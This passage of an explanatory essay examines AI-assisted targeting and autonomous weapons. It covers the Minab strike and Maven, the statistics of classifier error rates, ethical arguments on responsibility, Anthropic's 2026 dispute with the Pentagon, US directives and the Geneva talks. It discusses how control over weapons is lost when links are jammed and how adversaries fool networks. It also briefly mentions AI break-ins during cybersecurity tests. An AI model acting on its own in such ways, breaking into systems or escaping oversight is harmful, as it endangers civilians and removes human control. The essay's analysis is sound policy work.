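Erfan's headline goes further than the findings it summarises, which also include poor intelligence, old images and staffing cuts as causes. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. AI's exact role is unresolved. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but that is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry.

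None of these accounts gives the opacity of a neural network as a cause. If they are right, a clerk using paper records could have made the same recommendation, because those records would also have listed a military facility. The staff's misunderstanding of what Maven checked was a kind of opacity, but a sentence in a manual could have corrected it. The case looks more like a common-cause failure, since the same outdated record could mislead both the software and the people meant to catch its mistakes.

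If Petraeus is right, Minab also involved a targeting aid rather than an autonomous weapon, and it is evidence that a human veto over such an aid can fail, as the Patriot shootdowns had already suggested.

### From black box to lost control on the battlefield

Step 1 of the argument against delegation, that the system is a black box, is true of a weapon that recognises tanks with a large network, but not of the drone that dives at radar signals.

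Step 2 is the inference that designers cannot predict what the weapon will do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes predictability from understandability. A weapon can have one without the other, as a sealed calculator does. A network that had stopped 990 of 1,000 test rockets of one type would be fairly predictable against that type even if nobody could explain how it worked.

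War makes weapons hard to predict for reasons other than opacity. An enemy can gain by making conditions differ from those in the weapon's tests, for instance by covering tanks with wooden frames so that they look like lorries. An enemy may also want the weapon to hit the wrong people. In a letter to the defence secretary, the US senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger friendly fire or civilian deaths, since these could lead host countries to restrict American access to bases and airspace.

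Step 3 is the inference that designers do not control the weapon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition does not require predicting the system's actions, so it fits the reply that people can control what they cannot foresee.

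Supervising a weapon after launch requires a working connection. One reason armies want autonomous weapons is that enemies jam the radio links to remotely piloted drones. Once the link is gone, nobody can monitor the drone, veto an attack or switch it off, and the only safeguards left are those built in or set before launch. Step 3 is therefore true more often of individual attacks by weapons than of what lifts or hospital software do. But the cause is the lost link, and operators would be just as unable to intervene if the drone's rules were entirely readable.

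### Why a low error rate can mislead

The main alternative to predicting each attack is to measure how often the weapon makes mistakes, but the usual figures can be very misleading when targets are rare.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles are on the roads around a city and 50 of them are military. A classifier finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others as military.

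- It correctly flags 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 military vehicles, on average.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5 civilian vehicles.
- So it selects about 147 vehicles, and about two thirds of them are civilian.

The classifier identifies 99 per cent of all vehicles correctly, and its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure. But only 32 per cent of the vehicles it selects are really military, and this is the figure a commander needs. It depends on the mix of military and civilian vehicles in the area as well as on the classifier.

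| Where the classifier searches | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Civilian share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| City roads | 50 | 9,950 | 68% |
| Partly evacuated border zone | 50 | 450 | 9% |
| Closed military area | 50 | 50 | 1% |

To bring the civilian share of flagged vehicles on the city roads down to 5 per cent, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 civilian vehicle in 4,000. By the rule of three, showing that it meets this standard would require testing it on about 12,000 civilian vehicles without a single mistake, in conditions like those of the coming battle. Such a test is feasible in a peacetime city, but much harder in one where people have piled furniture on their cars and fled.

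Giving a drone only one missile limits the damage but does not make its target less likely to be civilian. If the drone attacks the first vehicle it selects, that vehicle still has about a two-thirds chance of being civilian.

Human approval may help less than people expect. If officers followed wrong recommendations as often as the flight simulator students did (about 65 per cent of the time) and approved all the correct ones, about 65 civilian vehicles would remain on the list with 47 or 48 military ones.

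A second classifier, using radar images for example, would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. It would wrongly flag only about one of the 99 or so civilian vehicles that the first had wrongly flagged. But if a fifth of those vehicles were farm lorries carrying long pipes, which both classifiers mistook for rocket launchers, then both would flag about 21 civilian vehicles, and nearly a third of the final list would be civilian.

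### Limits on area, time and target

In the table, changing where the weapon is used had a larger effect than most improvements to the classifier could. Commanders can therefore limit the harm an unpredictable weapon does by choosing where to use it, much as the Simplex design keeps a drone away from a fence whatever its network outputs.

For example, a commander might release four drones over a stretch of desert road. Each has a half-hour battery and one warhead, which can destroy one vehicle. However badly the network behaves, the drones can destroy at most four vehicles, and no civilian vehicles if none are on the road. The commander needs to know who is in the area but doesn't need to understand the network.

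Limits on time matter because civilians move. If one civilian car enters the area every half hour, a half-hour search will meet about one car and a day-long search about 48. Limits on the type of target matter because some targets are much easier to recognise than others. A warship at sea is hard to confuse with anything civilian, but it can be hard to tell from a camera image whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender.

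These limits have to hold in practice. Jamming can disrupt navigation and send a drone outside its area, and refugees may take a road that was empty an hour earlier. A limit also depends on the information used to set it. A rule that allowed attacks only on listed military facilities would have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, which was on the list.

Strict limits also rule out some of the uses that armies want most. For example, a weapon restricted to empty desert cannot be used in a city. This military disadvantage is one reason why governments disagree about making such limits compulsory.

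### The case against lethal delegation

Step 4 is the claim that high-stakes decisions need the kind of control that people lack over black boxes. The best-known defence of a similar claim about killing in war is the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that the ethics of war requires that somebody can justly be held responsible for each death, and he considered three candidates.

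The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, and cannot fairly be blamed for choices the weapon was designed to make on its own. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Holding the machine responsible would make no sense, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because the least that soldiers owe the people they kill, even enemies, is that someone takes responsibility for the death.

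Sparrow accepts that an officer can be responsible for a shell that lands in the wrong place, because the officer knew the risk when giving the order to fire. The same reasoning applies to many learned weapons. A commander who sends the classifier over the city roads, knowing that two thirds of the vehicles it selects will be civilian, is to blame for the results. Sparrow's responsibility gap remains where nobody could have foreseen even the rate of failure, which is a serious possibility for a black box in untested conditions. But Sparrow was thinking of machines that decide for reasons of their own, so his argument has less force against a drone that misreads the outline of a lorry.

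Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that people can close the gap by willingly accepting responsibility for whatever the weapon does. Because they cannot predict what the weapon will do, accepting responsibility is a gamble, which Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit". They think the gamble is permissible with non-lethal weapons but not with lethal ones.

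Gambling on an unpredictable system is more serious when the system is lethal. An officer who uses one to jam radios can usually repair the damage or compensate for it, but an officer who uses a lethal weapon risks other people's lives. Officers already take such risks when they order an artillery barrage or send frightened young soldiers to guard a checkpoint. If autonomous weapons are a worse gamble because nobody knows the odds, testing and strict limits could make some of them acceptable, but testing would not help if the gamble is worse because a machine selects the victim. Taddeo and Blanchard base their case on unpredictability, which fits the first explanation better.

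In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to rule out autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It also called for limits on the targets, area, duration, scale and situations in which other autonomous weapons are used.

The legal reasoning behind the call is strong. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Applying the second rule requires a reasonable estimate of the overall result in a particular place at a particular time, but an officer doesn't need to know which lorry a drone will hit. An opaque weapon used within narrow limits might allow such an estimate, although the ICRC's demand that people can also explain the weapon's effects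 could still exclude it.

### The case for conditional delegation

Ronald Arkin, who led the work on the ethical governor, thinks critics compare robots with ideal soldiers instead of real ones. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10 per cent admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers get frightened, tired and angry, and some want revenge. A robot is not subject to any of this and does not have to protect itself, so it can wait for more information before firing. An unmanned Patriot battery, for example, could have waited before firing at the Tornado, at the risk of losing some equipment.

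Arkin claims that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, not that they already do. His argument is a good one against any absolute version of step 4, because refusing to delegate could lead to more civilian deaths if soldiers behaved worse than robots.

However, comparing soldiers and drones only by their average behaviour ignores the possibility of a massacre. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of misreading a local gesture of surrender, about 10 will misread it. If 1,000 drones run the same software, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the software misreads the gesture, there will probably be no errors, but there is a 1 per cent chance that every drone will make the same one. The expected number of errors is 10 in both cases.

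Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, apply the comparison with bridges to weapons. If a bridge collapses under a load beyond the accepted standard, there may be nobody to blame. If it fails to meet the standard, the builders are to blame, and if the standard was too lax, whoever set it is also to blame. Simpson and Müller think regulators could set such a standard for autonomous weapons, and that the crucial moral question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. It would be unfair to protect soldiers by putting civilians in greater danger, so the weapons should not leave civilians worse off than they would be if the weapons were not used.

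This answers Sparrow without having to find a culprit for every death. It also places responsibility with people who can reduce the risk before the weapon is used. But engineers know a lot about wind, while an army knows much less about how an enemy will try to fool its network. People who use a bridge also benefit from it, and their own government usually regulates it. The civilians who live under a drone have no say in the standard, and the government that sets it has more reason to protect its own soldiers than to protect them.

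A standard for each attack would also overlook changes in the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers harm 4 civilians in every 100 attacks and drones harm 2. If cheap drones lead the army to make 300 attacks instead of 100, the number of civilians harmed rises from 4 to 6, even though each attack is less risky. Simpson and Müller's test would have to apply to the total risk that civilians face.

Both sides can agree about many cases. For example, the classifier on the city roads is unacceptable under both Sparrow's argument and the engineering standard. They disagree most about a weapon that has passed demanding tests, stays within strict limits and harms fewer civilians than soldiers would. Sparrow would still want someone to be justly responsible for each death, while Simpson and Müller would accept that sometimes nobody is to blame.

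### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, a developer's doubts about reliability became part of a public dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

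Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons because of their failure rates, and does not claim that machines should never decide to kill. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. He also argued that without proper oversight they could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary safeguards do not exist yet. His position is therefore a form of conditional delegation, but he gave no acceptable failure rate, so readers cannot tell from his statement when the condition would be met.

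Amodei's claim gained some support in July, when Anthropic disclosed the break-ins that occurred during its cybersecurity tests, though hacking is a different task from selecting targets.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. So the immediate dispute was about who sets the limits. The Pentagon argued that a private company should not overrule lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, a senior official there, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the military, as Fortune (2026) reported. Michael had a reasonable point, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so a promise to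 allow every lawful use would have covered them whatever the Pentagon intended at the time.

The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported in March that Anthropic planned to challenge the penalties in court.

The presidential order of June then told national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns. The rule has a sound purpose, because troops could die if a supplier switched off their equipment during a battle. But it also takes an interference mechanism away from the people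 who know the model best. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery has to persuade the government to act.

### The American directive

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. One of its aims is to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures, which are terms used in risk assessment. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force (also in AGORA's plain-text copy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*). It does not require a person to approve each attack, so an officer who chooses the area, time and type of target may have exercised enough judgement.

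Gallego summarises the directive's procedures as meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area, let people end their use and resist enemy manipulation. These safeguards do not depend on understanding a network's weights. They resemble the limits the ICRC wants, but the Pentagon can change its own directive.

In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, followed by a review every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Annual reviews are sensible for a technology that changes this fast. Gallego was concerned that 90 days might not be enough to work out how the changes would affect the risk to troops and civilians.

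Congress has considered putting some of the safeguards into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in its annual defence bill. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its safety testing, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it does not specify what human judgement would involve. Incident reports would be valuable because outsiders otherwise have no failure rate to examine.

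Written safeguards also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the division helping to teach the guidelines had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a system that nobody monitors would not meet the White House's definition of controllability.

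The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous systems. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". A new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth could be right if delay would leave American troops facing better-armed enemies, but he gave no estimate of either the risk of delay or the risk of imperfect alignment, and judging his argument requires both.

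### The Geneva talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted them to agree on binding rules by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

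The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, Jurist reports, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

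Russia is right that the existing duties to distinguish civilians and avoid excessive harm apply to any weapon. But they set no minimum for testing an opaque weapon and no limit on how large an area it may search or how long it may run. An army could release the classifier over the city roads and defend the decision by citing the classifier's 99 per cent accuracy. New rules could require the army to estimate the civilian share of the targets beforehand, and they would not have to settle whether machines should ever be allowed to kill.

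ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she granted that people could view it pessimistically. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them could also block a binding agreement in 2028.
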